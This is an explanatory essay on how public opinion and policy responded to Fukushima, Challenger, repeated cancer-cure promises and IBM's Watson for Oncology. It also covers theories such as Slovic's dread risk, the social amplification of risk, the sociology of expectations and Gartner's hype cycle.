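On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply needed to control the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. More than 150,000 people had to leave the surrounding area. Between 21 March and 10 April, WIN-Gallup International, a network of pollsters separate from the American company Gallup, surveyed people in 47 countries. It asked whether they favoured or opposed nuclear energy as one way to provide the world's electricity, and what their view had been before the earthquake.

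*Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 of these countries. Support for nuclear power was 46.5%, down from the 51% who recalled supporting it before the accident. Support was practically unchanged in Spain and fell in every other country, by amounts ranging from one point in Colombia to 19 in Iraq. The analysis excluded Morocco, where support appeared to rise by 20 points, as an outlier. It also excluded Japan, the only country to experience the accident directly. According to RED C, the network's Irish member, supporters in Japan outnumbered opponents by 34 points before the earthquake, but opponents led by seven points afterwards.

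The poll first interviewed people after the accident, so it relied on their memory of what they used to think. Over many years, people tend to underestimate how much their opinions have changed. Latré and colleagues think these respondents probably overestimated the change, because the accident was heavily covered in the news and interviewers asked whether they knew of it before asking about their earlier views. Bauer and colleagues agree that people overstated their own shift. Yet when they compared polls taken in 23 countries between 1999 and 2012, they estimated that Fukushima had lowered acceptance by about nine points, twice the fall in the WIN-Gallup poll. The two figures cover different countries and periods, so comparing them can't show whether respondents overstated or understated their shift.

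*Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy*, from the polling firm Ipsos, reports a more dramatic result. Its 24-country poll for Reuters in 2011 put support at 38%, down from 54%. Ipsos also found that 26% of opponents said the crisis in Japan had caused their decision. If the remaining 62% of respondents were all opponents, 26% of them would be 16% of the whole sample, which matches the reported fall. The 54% figure therefore looks like an estimate based on people's own explanations rather than an earlier poll. Such an estimate could overstate the fall, because someone who had doubted nuclear power for years might well name Fukushima as the reason.

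The BBC World Service commissioned GlobeScan to interview 23,231 people in 23 countries between July and September 2011. GlobeScan compared some of the results with a baseline from its own 2005 polls. It reported in *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011) that opposition to new reactors had increased significantly in most of the countries it had tracked but had changed little in Britain and the United States. The comparison's weakness is that much else could have changed people's minds in the six years between the polls.

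### Why countries reacted differently

*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) used the WIN-Gallup poll to compare 42 countries and found that public acceptance of nuclear power fell more in countries farther from Japan. It also fell more where the press was less free, and less where nuclear plants supplied more of the country's energy. One possible explanation for the unexpected result on distance is that information reaching distant countries is less accurate, which leaves more room for fear.

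Latré and colleagues analysed the same poll with a multilevel model, which takes into account that respondents from one country tend to resemble each other. They found that support fell more in countries closer to the accident, and that neither press freedom nor reliance on nuclear energy made a significant difference. But the effect of distance disappeared when they excluded China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Support fell by 14 points in China and 12 in South Korea. People in these four places may have feared the radiation. They also had more reason to reconsider nuclear power, because their governments were building or planning reactors and some of these places face similar earthquakes and tsunamis.

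Support also fell more in countries that were already building new reactors, perhaps because nuclear energy was an active political issue there, but this result disappeared without China and Russia. With only 41 countries, two or three can change the result, so findings about any single national characteristic deserve little confidence.

Bauer and colleagues proposed that countries respond to a new accident much as they responded to earlier ones. They tested this on the 11 countries, excluding Japan, that had polls from around the time of both Chernobyl and Fukushima. The correlation between the falls in acceptance after the two accidents was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With so few countries, the 95% margin of error runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.96, and Italy, which reacted most strongly to both accidents, may account for much of the relationship. Responses to Three Mile Island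 and Fukushima were not correlated. The results are more consistent with a lasting national outlook on nuclear power than with a reaction to distance from the accident alone, but are far from proof.

Newspapers may have helped sustain these national differences. Latré and colleagues cite studies in which a high share of articles in Germany and Belgium, but not in Britain, discussed what Fukushima meant for the reader's own country. German readers were therefore more likely to see the accident presented as a story about German reactors.

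### American support since Fukushima

Shortly after the Fukushima accident, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans were more concerned about a nuclear disaster at home. In the same poll, 44% favoured building nuclear plants in the United States and 47% were opposed, according to Beyond Nuclear's *New Gallup poll shows waning support in U.S. for nuclear power*. Gallup has also long asked whether people favour using nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Support on that question was the same in March 2012 as it had been days before the accident, at 57%.

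The larger fall in support came between 2015 and 2016, without an accident. Common Dreams' *First Majority Americans Now Oppose Nuclear Energy* (2016) reports that support fell from 51% to 44% and opposition rose from 43% to 54%, the first majority against nuclear energy since Gallup began asking the question in 1994. Support fell by 15 points among Republicans and eight among Democrats. Low fuel prices at the time may have made nuclear power seem less necessary. Someone who had polled Americans only in 2010 and 2016 would probably have blamed Fukushima for the fall.

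Support has since recovered. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001), Rosa already thought the industry's prospects looked better than they had for decades, partly because nuclear plants could supply electricity without adding much to climate change. Bisconti's *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy* (2022) reported the highest support in a series of 85 surveys that began in 1983. In March 2025, Gallup found 61% in favour, one point below its 2010 record. Pew found that 59% wanted more nuclear plants in 2025, up from 43% in 2020.

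In Gallup's series, overall support for nuclear power fell by 18 points between 2010 and 2016 and then rose by 17 by 2025. These swings make it hard to accept fully the argument of *Nuclear Cognition* (2022) that little has happened since the 1970s that might shift opinion. The paper holds that attitudes split along cultural lines in that decade, which may explain who supports nuclear power and why the gap between the parties persists.

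### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. The dead included Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, and many children were watching in their classrooms. Jon Miller, who studied public attitudes to science, surveyed the same people before and after the disaster and found that support for the space programme held or rose. Miller told KPBS (2011), a Californian public broadcaster, that the explosion shocked people so much because most had thought it would never happen.

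Other polls agree with Miller's. In 1984, 21% of Americans wanted to increase spending on space and 23% wanted to reduce it. Just after the explosion, 26% wanted an increase and 14% a reduction, according to Gallup (2003). In March 1986, 80% wanted the shuttle flights to continue and 17% did not. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported from the same poll that 69% still thought civilians should take part in future missions, even though a civilian had just died on Challenger. Confidence in NASA was more mixed, with 38% having a great deal and 19% little or none.

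Grief and sympathy probably account for some of this support. According to HuffPost, the share who said the shuttle programme was worth it peaked immediately after the loss of Challenger and again after Columbia broke up in 2003. Like the enthusiasm for the Salk vaccine in April 1955, these feelings may soon have faded.

Challenger and Chernobyl can be compared directly in a series of national surveys because both happened in the first four months of 1986. The surveys asked whether the benefits of nuclear power and scientific research outweighed the risks, and whether the benefits of space exploration outweighed the costs. The table gives the percentages who said the benefits strongly outweighed the risks or costs, as reported in the American Institute of Physics' *Science and Engineering Indicators* (1996).

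| | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 28% | 18% | 24% | 17% |
| Space exploration | 27% | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| Scientific research | 44% | 57% | 47% | 42% |

Between 1985 and 1988, strong support fell by ten points for nuclear power and by five for space exploration. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, so a five-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, at least before allowing for weighting. Enthusiasm for scientific research rose over the same period, which suggests that Americans had not turned against science in general. Strong support for space exploration kept falling until 1992 although no other shuttle was lost, so Challenger may not have caused the decline.

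Views on spending seemed to move the other way. The National Science Board's *Public assessment of spending, by policy area* (2020) shows that the share who thought the government spent too little on space exploration rose from 9% in 1985 to 17% in 1988, then fell back to 9% in 1990. But it had also been 17% in 1983, so the 1985 figure may have been unusually low, making the later rise look larger. Together, the polls rule out a collapse in support after Challenger, but they are too inconsistent to establish a lasting increase.

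### Dread, unknown risk and signal value

In a 1987 article in the journal Science, the psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation for why some accidents alarm people far more than others. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether people can control the risk, whether its effects are delayed, and whether it could kill many people at once. Hazards that scored high on one quality often scored high on certain others, so the researchers used a statistical method called factor analysis to reduce the qualities to two main dimensions.

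Slovic called the first dimension "dread risk". A hazard scores high if people feel that they can't control it, that it could be catastrophic and fatal, and that those who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. The second dimension, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists, and slow to cause noticeable harm. Dread risk predicted how risky people thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, much better than unknown risk did. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions. When college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, both groups put nuclear power first. Experts, whose rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths, put it twentieth.

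An accident's signal value is how far people take it as a sign of worse to come, regardless of the damage it did. Slovic's example was a train wreck, which can kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people understand how trains crash and do not expect the next crash to be far worse. A small reactor accident, however, leads many people to think that the experts have misjudged the danger. He argued that this was why Three Mile Island had such costly consequences for the industry, even though it caused no immediate deaths.

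This helps to explain the contrast with Challenger. The astronauts had volunteered, and another explosion would kill another crew but not a city's population. A presidential commission traced the disaster to a seal in one of the booster rockets. It also criticised NASA's management, but engineers could correct the fault in the seal. People who live near a nuclear plant have seldom chosen the risk, and they can easily imagine an accident worse than the last one. The effects of fallout on European attitudes are also consistent with the idea that public reactions depend on who is in danger.

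Attitudes before the accidents also differed. Support for nuclear power had been falling for several years before Three Mile Island, whereas the space programme was already popular in the polls Launius collected. Most people seem to accept that space travel is dangerous, and the National Academies concluded that risk was not a central reason for opposing human missions. In a 2004 poll that reminded people of the Columbia disaster, 73% still wanted to send humans into space.

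We can't tell which of these differences mattered most. The shuttle was more popular than nuclear power, endangered fewer people and gave less reason to fear a larger disaster, and all three would have protected its reputation. To separate their effects, researchers would need cases such as a popular technology whose accident raised fears of a larger disaster, and none of these four disasters fits that description.

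### The social amplification of risk

Slovic's two dimensions describe how individuals see a hazard. In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues published a framework for what happens as news of a hazard spreads through a society. They called the process the "social amplification of risk", although it can also reduce the public's response.

The process begins with an event, or with a report that a hazard exists. Somebody selects details and turns them into a message, which then passes through what the framework calls "stations": scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups, and friends and relatives. Each can add an interpretation, emphasise part of the message or leave something out. The volume and drama of the coverage matter, as do the associations of its words and pictures and whether experts disagree in public. Disagreement can raise fear even when one side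 is reassuring, because it suggests that nobody fully understands the danger.

People next interpret the message using mental shortcuts, their existing values and the opinions of groups they belong to. Some act on it, for example by avoiding a product, joining a protest or demanding a new law. Their actions have consequences such as lost sales, lawsuits, stricter regulation and distrust of the organisations involved. These consequences affect the company responsible first, then the rest of its industry and sometimes other technologies. They can also become news and start the process again.

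Fukushima illustrates several of the steps. Newspapers in Germany and Belgium covered the Japanese accident as a domestic story, campaigners and politicians took up the issue, and the consequences reached power companies with no connection to the plant. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* used Japanese surveys to look for effects beyond nuclear power, examining whether the accident had changed how people saw the risks of climate change. According to the paper, few studies compare attitudes from before and after a disaster, so researchers have seldom been able to follow the whole process.

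The framework is better at describing a reaction afterwards than at predicting one, because a researcher can call a sharp change in opinion amplification and a negligible change attenuation. One testable expectation is that a free press spreads alarm more readily than a controlled one. Latré and colleagues found no such effect after Fukushima, and support for nuclear power fell by 14 points in China, where the state controls the media.

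### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Slovic also proposed that bad news lowers trust more than equally good news raises it. He published the experiment behind this "asymmetry principle" in 1993. In it, 103 college students imagined living near a large nuclear power plant. They read 45 possible news items about the plant's management, said whether each would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and rated the strength of the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful).

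The items that lowered trust had much stronger effects. Many students gave the highest rating to news that officials had covered up a safety problem, but few gave it to a year without reported problems. The only trust-building item with a substantial effect was the plant setting up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut it down.

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events, such as accidents and lies, are more specific and noticeable than safe operation, in which nothing happens. People also give bad events more weight. They tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Finally, distrust perpetuates itself, because people who distrust an organisation avoid dealing with it and interpret its later actions with suspicion.

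The experiment is limited because the students were predicting their own reactions, which people often get wrong. The good and bad items were also not equally significant. A cover-up reveals a great deal about a company's managers, whereas everyone expects a nuclear plant to have a quiet year. To show that bad news is stronger in itself, an experiment would have to match it with good news that was just as surprising and informative.

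Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon raised a different objection in 2004. Nuclear power was unpopular when Slovic ran his experiment, so bad news may have had more influence simply because it confirmed what most people already believed. They tested this with a survey on genetically modified food in Britain, where opinion was mostly negative. Bad news again had more effect on trust overall, but people with clear views for or against the food mostly gave more weight to news that fitted those views. Bad news still had the greater effect on people in the middle, so prior beliefs explain much of the asymmetry but not all of it.

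The polls after real accidents fit this revised version fairly well. *Reconciling nuclear risk* notes that supporters of nuclear power in Britain, France and Sweden remained favourable despite the news from Fukushima. In the panel study after Chernobyl, ambivalent supporters were less steady than opponents, as expected if bad news most influences people without firm opinions. The third of Americans who were undecided about AI in Pew's survey may be similarly influenced by bad news.

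### Effects on policy

An accident can change policy a lot while changing public opinion only a little, or the reverse. After Three Mile Island, more Americans still favoured building nuclear plants than opposed it, but US regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason. Costs had been rising and orders falling for several years, and stricter safety rules made plants even more expensive.

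The shuttle programme also changed more than public opinion did. NASA flew no shuttles for 32 months after Challenger, and President Ronald Reagan stopped the agency from using them to launch most commercial satellites, even though four-fifths of the public had wanted the flights to continue.

Germany made the most drastic decision after Fukushima. An earlier government had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010. Within days of the accident, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. By the end of June 2011, parliament had voted to close the rest by 2022. In GlobeScan's poll that summer, 52% of Germans supported shutting down all the country's nuclear plants, a narrow majority for such a large change.

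The decision came quickly because Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party with seats in parliament, and a recent phase-out law to return to. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2017), who studied policy after Fukushima in several democracies, suggest that an accident is more likely to change policy when protest is intense, agrees with public opinion and has major political allies. Protest is more likely when campaigners can draw on an existing debate and organisations. Britain lacked most of these conditions and went ahead with plans for new reactors.

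Policy can also outlast the opinions that helped produce it. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans said the decision to abandon nuclear power was wrong.

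## Cancer cures that were promised, 1971–2018

Between 1971 and 2018, politicians, charities, newspapers and companies repeatedly told Americans that science was close to curing cancer. Most of these promises failed gradually, in clinical trials that few people outside medicine followed, so there is usually no single date for researchers to compare polls before and after, as there is with a nuclear accident. Gene therapy was the exception, because an experimental treatment killed an 18-year-old volunteer in 1999 and his death became national news.

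### The war on cancer

Americans expected a cure for cancer long before their government declared war on it in 1971. In 1949, 88% told Gallup that scientists would find one within fifty years and 7% disagreed, according to the blog post *A cure for cancer?* (2013). Some scientists were just as hopeful. Kenneth Endicott, who directed a federal programme in the 1950s that tested thousands of chemicals as cancer drugs, predicted that "the complete cure" was "almost sure to follow", as the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* recounts.

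In December 1969, a committee founded by the philanthropist Mary Lasker bought full-page advertisements in the New York Times and the Washington Post telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. Nixon adopted the idea in his 1971 State of the Union address, announcing $100 million to find a cure. That May he sent Congress a bill for what he called "the cancer cure program" (Nixon, 1971, *Remarks About a Proposed National Cancer Program*). He compared the task to splitting the atom and landing on the Moon. Critics replied that Apollo's engineers had started with a complete theory of gravity, whereas nobody yet knew what made a cell cancerous.

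Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *Mission Possible?* says the campaign against cancer led the public to expect a cure very soon, and that many leading scientists opposed it because they feared it would draw attention away from other research. The oncologist Otis Brawley told Retro Report, a maker of historical documentaries, that some people had predicted victory by the 1976 bicentennial. By August 1975, NBC was telling viewers there was "little tangible to show" for the money.

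Death rates supported the sceptics for the next decade. In 1986, John Bailar and Elaine Smith calculated in the New England Journal of Medicine that, after adjusting for an ageing population, the US cancer death rate had risen by about 9% between 1962 and 1982. The rate peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because doctors detect cancer earlier and treat it better. The act helped by setting up a national system of cancer centres and expanding the clinical trials network, as the National Cancer Institute notes. Nixon's promise was badly wrong about the date, but the research the act paid for was useful, so a taxpayer could have stopped believing in an imminent cure and still thought the money well spent.

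### Interferon

In London in 1957, Alick Isaacs and Jean Lindenmann discovered and named interferon, a protein that cells release when a virus infects them and that makes neighbouring cells resistant. British newspapers called it a viral penicillin, but for two decades scientists could hardly obtain any. Most of the supply came from a laboratory in Helsinki, which in 1979 extracted 400 milligrams from 90,000 pints of donated blood, according to Time's 1980 cover story *Will the natural drug interferon fulfill its early promise?*

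Interferon slowed tumours in mice, and in the 1970s the Swedish doctor Hans Strander gave it to patients with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mostly affects the young. Time reported that more than half of his 44 patients were alive after five years, compared with under a quarter of a group who had not received it. But Strander had not assigned patients to the two groups at random, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Friedman and Contente (2009) write in *Interferons as Therapy for Viral and Neoplastic Diseases* that later work showed the study was flawed.

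Mathilde Krim, a researcher at Memorial Sloan Kettering, nevertheless campaigned for larger trials. The historian Toine Pieters described her plans as a "house of cards" that rested almost entirely on Strander's first 14 patients (Timmermann, 2019, *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*). Lasker supported her. In an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), Lasker said interferon appealed to her because the body makes it naturally and it did not seem to be toxic. Many others were attracted to it for the same reason, since chemotherapy was then notorious for its side effects. But interferon can also have serious side effects, including fever, exhaustion and depression.

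In August 1978, the American Cancer Society spent $2 million on interferon for trials, its largest research grant until then. Its head of research, Frank Rauscher, had previously been so doubtful about interferon that he called himself "about the most negative person in the country" on it, so his change of mind was influential. Within two years, drug companies had put as much as $150 million into interferon and the National Cancer Institute had offered to buy up to $9 million worth. The evidence was still slight. In the first results from the society's trials, seven of 16 patients with advanced breast cancer improved, five of them enough to count as partial remissions, and tumours shrank substantially in three of 11 patients with a cancer of the bone marrow.

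The public heard mostly hopeful news about interferon. Wagstaff (1984), in *Interferon and cancer*, complained that the media had distorted the drug's importance, and wrote that every clinician who dealt with cancer patients must have been asked for it. By then, genetically engineered bacteria could produce enough interferon for proper trials. Time's *What's Become of Interferon?* reported that it slowed some tumours and had no effect on others.

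Interferon still became useful, although mostly against diseases other than cancer. Most cancer patients who asked for it in 1980 got little from it. Friedman and Contente report that about 15% of kidney cancers that had spread responded to interferon alone. From 1991 doctors used it widely against hepatitis C, and a related form reduces relapses in multiple sclerosis. The exaggerated early hopes gave companies a reason to clone the interferon genes, and none of these treatments would have been practical without cloning.

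### Endostatin and the front page

Important findings usually get more coverage, so the effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of evidence. A newspaper accidentally created a good test in 1998 when it gave great prominence to a result that was already five months old.

Judah Folkman, a surgeon at Children's Hospital in Boston, had argued for decades that a tumour can't grow large without new blood vessels, and that a drug that blocked them would starve it. On 27 November 1997, he and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a protein called endostatin repeatedly shrank tumours in mice without the tumours becoming resistant. The New York Times covered the finding on an inside page. Shares in EntreMed, the small Maryland company that held the commercial rights, rose 28%.

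On Sunday 3 May 1998, the Times put endostatin and a related protein, angiostatin, on its front page. The reporter, Gina Kolata, included the necessary cautions but also quoted James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, as saying that Folkman would cure cancer in two years. According to the National Association of Science Writers (1998), Watson wrote to the paper that he remembered the conversation quite differently. The National Cancer Institute said that the article contained no new information (Pharmaceutical Online, *National Cancer Institute Addresses Anti-Angiogenesis Issues*, 1998).

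EntreMed's shares opened on Monday at $85, up from about $12 on Friday. They closed at nearly $52, a 330% rise that added $509 million to the company's value, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998).

The economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev studied the episode in a 2001 article in the Journal of Finance, subtitled "A Nonevent That Made Stock Prices Soar". The closing prices in the table come from their article, except the 8 May price, which comes from Time.

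| Date | News | EntreMed's closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 1997 | Day before the Nature paper | $11.88 |
| 28 November 1997 | First trading day after it | $15.25 |
| 1 May 1998 | Friday before the front page | $12.06 |
| 4 May 1998 | Monday after it | $51.81 |
| 8 May 1998 | End of that week | $33.25 |
| 12 November 1998 | Report that other laboratories could not repeat the result | $24.88 |

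The original finding raised the share price by a little over $3, but that gain had disappeared by May. The front-page story then raised it by almost $40, and the shares closed above $30 throughout the next three weeks. Even after the Wall Street Journal reported in November that other laboratories had failed to reproduce Folkman's results, the price was double what it had been before the front-page story. The excitement also spread to companies with no stake in endostatin. Huberman and Regev found seven other biotechnology shares that rose by more than 25% on the same Monday.

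The share price is an imperfect measure of public opinion, because some buyers probably had no view on endostatin and expected to sell to somebody more excited. People also had some reason to take notice when eminent scientists praised the work in a respected newspaper, even though the experiments were old. But patients responded too, and oncologists across the country were overwhelmed by people seeking the treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cancer Drugs Face Long Road From Mice to Men* (1998). A prominent story can apparently change what people hope for even when the evidence has not changed.

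Those who knew the research best were more cautious. Folkman told The Harvard Crimson that he had never used the word "cure". In Time's *How to tell the hope from the hype* (1998), Richard Klausner, head of the National Cancer Institute, said that "we have cured mice of cancer for decades" but without the same success in people. Drug companies estimated that an approved product would need at least ten years of trials.

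Trials in patients began in 1999. The drug appeared safe, but few tumours shrank. In 2006, Matthew Kulke and colleagues reported a trial of 42 people with advanced neuroendocrine tumours in which no patient's tumour shrank enough to count as a response. Chinese regulators approved a modified version for lung cancer in 2005, after a trial with about 500 patients in which adding it to chemotherapy extended the typical time before the disease worsened from 3.6 to 6.3 months. Folkman's theory had more success with a different drug, bevacizumab, which also blocks the growth of blood vessels. It won American approval in 2004 after it lengthened median survival in advanced bowel cancer by nearly five months.

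### Gene therapy and Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by giving a patient's cells new or corrected genes, often carried by a modified virus. Doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the first approved trial in September 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune disorder. Cancer soon became the most common target. By 1995, more than a hundred gene therapy trials had produced no clear successes. An expert panel appointed by the NIH director concluded that researchers and their sponsors had oversold their results and led the public to think the field was more advanced than it was.

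Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a rare liver disorder in which the body can't properly clear ammonia. Diet and medicine controlled it. At 18 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was not expected to help him but might lead to a treatment for babies with the fatal form. On 13 September 1999, doctors infused a modified cold virus into his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

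The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the consent form had not mentioned monkeys that died after similar treatments. The institute's director, James Wilson, had founded a company with a financial interest in the research. The FDA halted the institute's human trials in January 2000. The Senate held hearings, and investors became wary of the whole field.

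One death had consequences far beyond the trial, much as Slovic's idea of signal value would predict. Volunteers die in other medical research without causing a national scandal, but this investigation gave people reason to suspect that other researchers were also hiding bad results. In Slovic's nuclear experiment, that kind of news lowered trust the most.

The public's eventual view of gene therapy itself is less clear. In a 1986 poll for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 83% of Americans approved of altering human cells to cure a usually fatal genetic disease. Pollsters afterwards asked about gene therapy much less often than about nuclear power, so there is no good series of polls to measure the effect of Gelsinger's death. The responses of regulators, universities and investors can be documented.

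Gene therapy then raised hope and alarm a second time. In 2000, a team in Paris reported that it had restored the immune systems of boys born without working ones. But the inserted gene later caused leukaemia in five of 20 children treated in Paris and London, and one of them died. In August 2017, the FDA approved Kymriah, a leukaemia treatment developed at the University of Pennsylvania, where Gelsinger had died 18 years earlier. A laboratory adds a gene to the patient's own immune cells so that they attack the cancer. In the main trial, 83% of 63 children and young adults went into remission within three months.

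### Watson for Oncology

IBM made the first widely advertised promise that AI would transform cancer care. In February 2011, its question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the television quiz "Jeopardy!" in front of 15 million viewers (IEEE Spectrum, *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*). The next day, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that the scientist who had led Watson's development warned colleagues to be careful about what they promised.

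Winning the quiz was an achievement, but it was poor evidence that Watson could help doctors. A quiz question has one correct answer that somebody has already written down. Oncologists work from incomplete records full of abbreviations and errors, and they often disagree about the best treatment because no trial has settled the matter.

In October 2013, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer", according to Fierce Biotech. The project, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, was supposed to read patients' records and the scientific literature and suggest treatments. It cost about $62 million. University of Texas auditors found that almost $40 million had gone to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without the board's approval, according to CIO. IBM ended its support in September 2016, when no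 doctor was using the system to treat patients.

The failure was partly administrative. Advisory Board (2021) notes that MD Anderson had changed its electronic records system and Watson had difficulty reading the new one. The auditors did not judge the quality of Watson's medical advice, and IBM maintained that the pilot had succeeded, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. Lynda Chin, who led the project, identified a more basic obstacle, which was that Watson would have needed detailed data on far more people than any one hospital could supply to discover which patients benefit from which treatments.

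IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, and sold it to hospitals around the world for between $200 and $1,000 per patient. The medical news site STAT investigated it in September 2017, and Scientific American republished the article as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the software listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught it which treatments they preferred for which patients, and it did not learn from whether those patients survived. An IBM salesperson had nevertheless said that it could find new approaches to cancer care.

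Doctors elsewhere who used Watson were therefore getting a second opinion from one hospital in New York. At a hospital in Copenhagen, local specialists agreed with the software in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. In other countries, agreement reached 96% for some cancers. But even perfect agreement would show only that Watson could reproduce existing practice, and IBM had run no clinical trial of whether patients did better. The software was probably most useful where expertise was scarcest. At a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly every time.

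In July 2018, STAT obtained internal IBM presentations from the previous summer. Company specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson, according to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. The presentations attributed the errors largely to training on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients. Morris (2018) notes in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that there was no sign the advice had harmed anyone. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business.

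Many more people saw Watson win on television than learned of its failure in hospitals, which emerged through an audit, leaked slides and specialist reporting, with no victim for newspapers to feature. Nobody appears to have polled the public on Watson's medical record. If the failure did discourage people about AI in medicine, the effect was limited, because in 2024 medical care was still one of the areas where Americans most expected AI to do good.

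### How a promise becomes a commitment

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a future technology attract money and allies, and what happens when the promises fail. Its central claim is that expectations help shape the future as well as describe it, because people act on them before anyone knows whether they are true.

In the 1990s Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, worked out the main steps by which a promising line of research turns from an option into an obligation. Somebody claims that the research could meet an important need. If enough others accept the claim, funders and companies put it on their agendas and assign money and staff to it. Researchers who used the promise to win support then have to deliver, and competitors join because they don't want to be left behind if it comes true. By then the evidence may be no better than it was at the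 start.

The American Cancer Society's grant gave interferon respectability, companies took the grant as a reason to invest, and each company's investment put pressure on the others. Timmermann found a 1979 memo in which negotiators for the Swiss drug company Roche called the biotechnology firm Genentech's demands "outrageous" but accepted a deal as the only realistic way to clone the interferon gene. By 2017, 7,000 people worked in IBM's Watson health division and management was counting on it to help reverse years of falling revenue, so admitting that the product was immature would have been expensive.

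Distance from the research affects how confident people are. Nik Brown and Mike Michael (2003) took up an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the designers and users of nuclear missiles. MacKenzie found that the people who produce knowledge know its weaknesses and have doubts. Managers and users who are committed to the technology but don't do the research are the most certain. Outsiders who distrust the institutions or favour a rival technology also have strong doubts. He called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty is lowest in the group between the researchers and the outsiders.

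Folkman's caution and the warning inside IBM match the theory, as does the complaint of Mark Kris, the lead trainer of Watson for Oncology, that people only wanted to hear that Watson was the answer. The war on cancer matches it poorly, because Endicott ran the chemotherapy programme and leading oncologists supported Lasker's campaign. Researchers who need funding have reasons to sound surer in public than they are in the laboratory, so people close to the work are not always modest about it. The public has no fixed place in the pattern, since some people trust the institutions and adopt their confidence, while others are suspicious from the start.

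News coverage helps spread confidence in new cancer drugs without the doubts. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* cites studies which found that reporting was usually unbalanced and exaggerated the drugs' benefits. It traces some of this to company press releases in which senior doctors and patient groups praise drugs that offer very small gains.

When a promise fails, its supporters seldom give up on the whole field. Brown and Michael describe how people retell past failures in a way that makes room for the next promise, for example by saying the earlier attempt lacked a technique that now exists. Mads Borup and colleagues (2006), in a survey of the literature, treat swings between hope and disappointment as common with new technologies. After a disappointment, funders may still become reluctant to believe the next claim, even a sound one.

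Interferon was first seen as a penicillin for viruses and then as a cure for cancer, but by the late 1990s and early 2000s it had disappointed researchers so much that it was known as a "dead drug", according to *Cancer cell‐intrinsic type 1 interferon*, a review from July 2026. The same review calls it part of a "new frontier" in cancer treatment and counts more than 100 completed trials of interferon and of drugs that affect its production. The White House also renewed the political promise in January 2016, when it launched a $1 billion National Cancer Moonshot, 45 years after Nixon compared curing cancer to Apollo.

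This research consists mostly of case studies, and scholars have tended to choose technologies with dramatic histories. It is better at explaining why funders and companies commit themselves than at predicting what the public will believe. It also provides no way to tell a false promise from a true one in advance. The polio campaign, which succeeded, also raised money by promising a vaccine that did not yet exist.

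### The hype cycle

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology consultancy Gartner, introduced a simpler account of the same ups and downs in 1995, called the "hype cycle". In this model, a breakthrough sets off publicity, and expectations rise to an inflated peak. They collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" when products fall short, then recover to a plateau of productive use as users learn what the technology can do.

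The curve is not a general law, though it is easy to recognise in hindsight. In 2013, van Lente and two colleagues compared the histories of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns of hype varied widely. The investor Michael Mullany examined the charts Gartner published each year from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, dozens appeared in only one year's chart, and very few could be followed through all the stages. Gartner's analysts also use their own judgement to place each technology on the curve. The model sets no time limit for recovery, so a believer can always say that a technology that stays unpopular is still in the trough.

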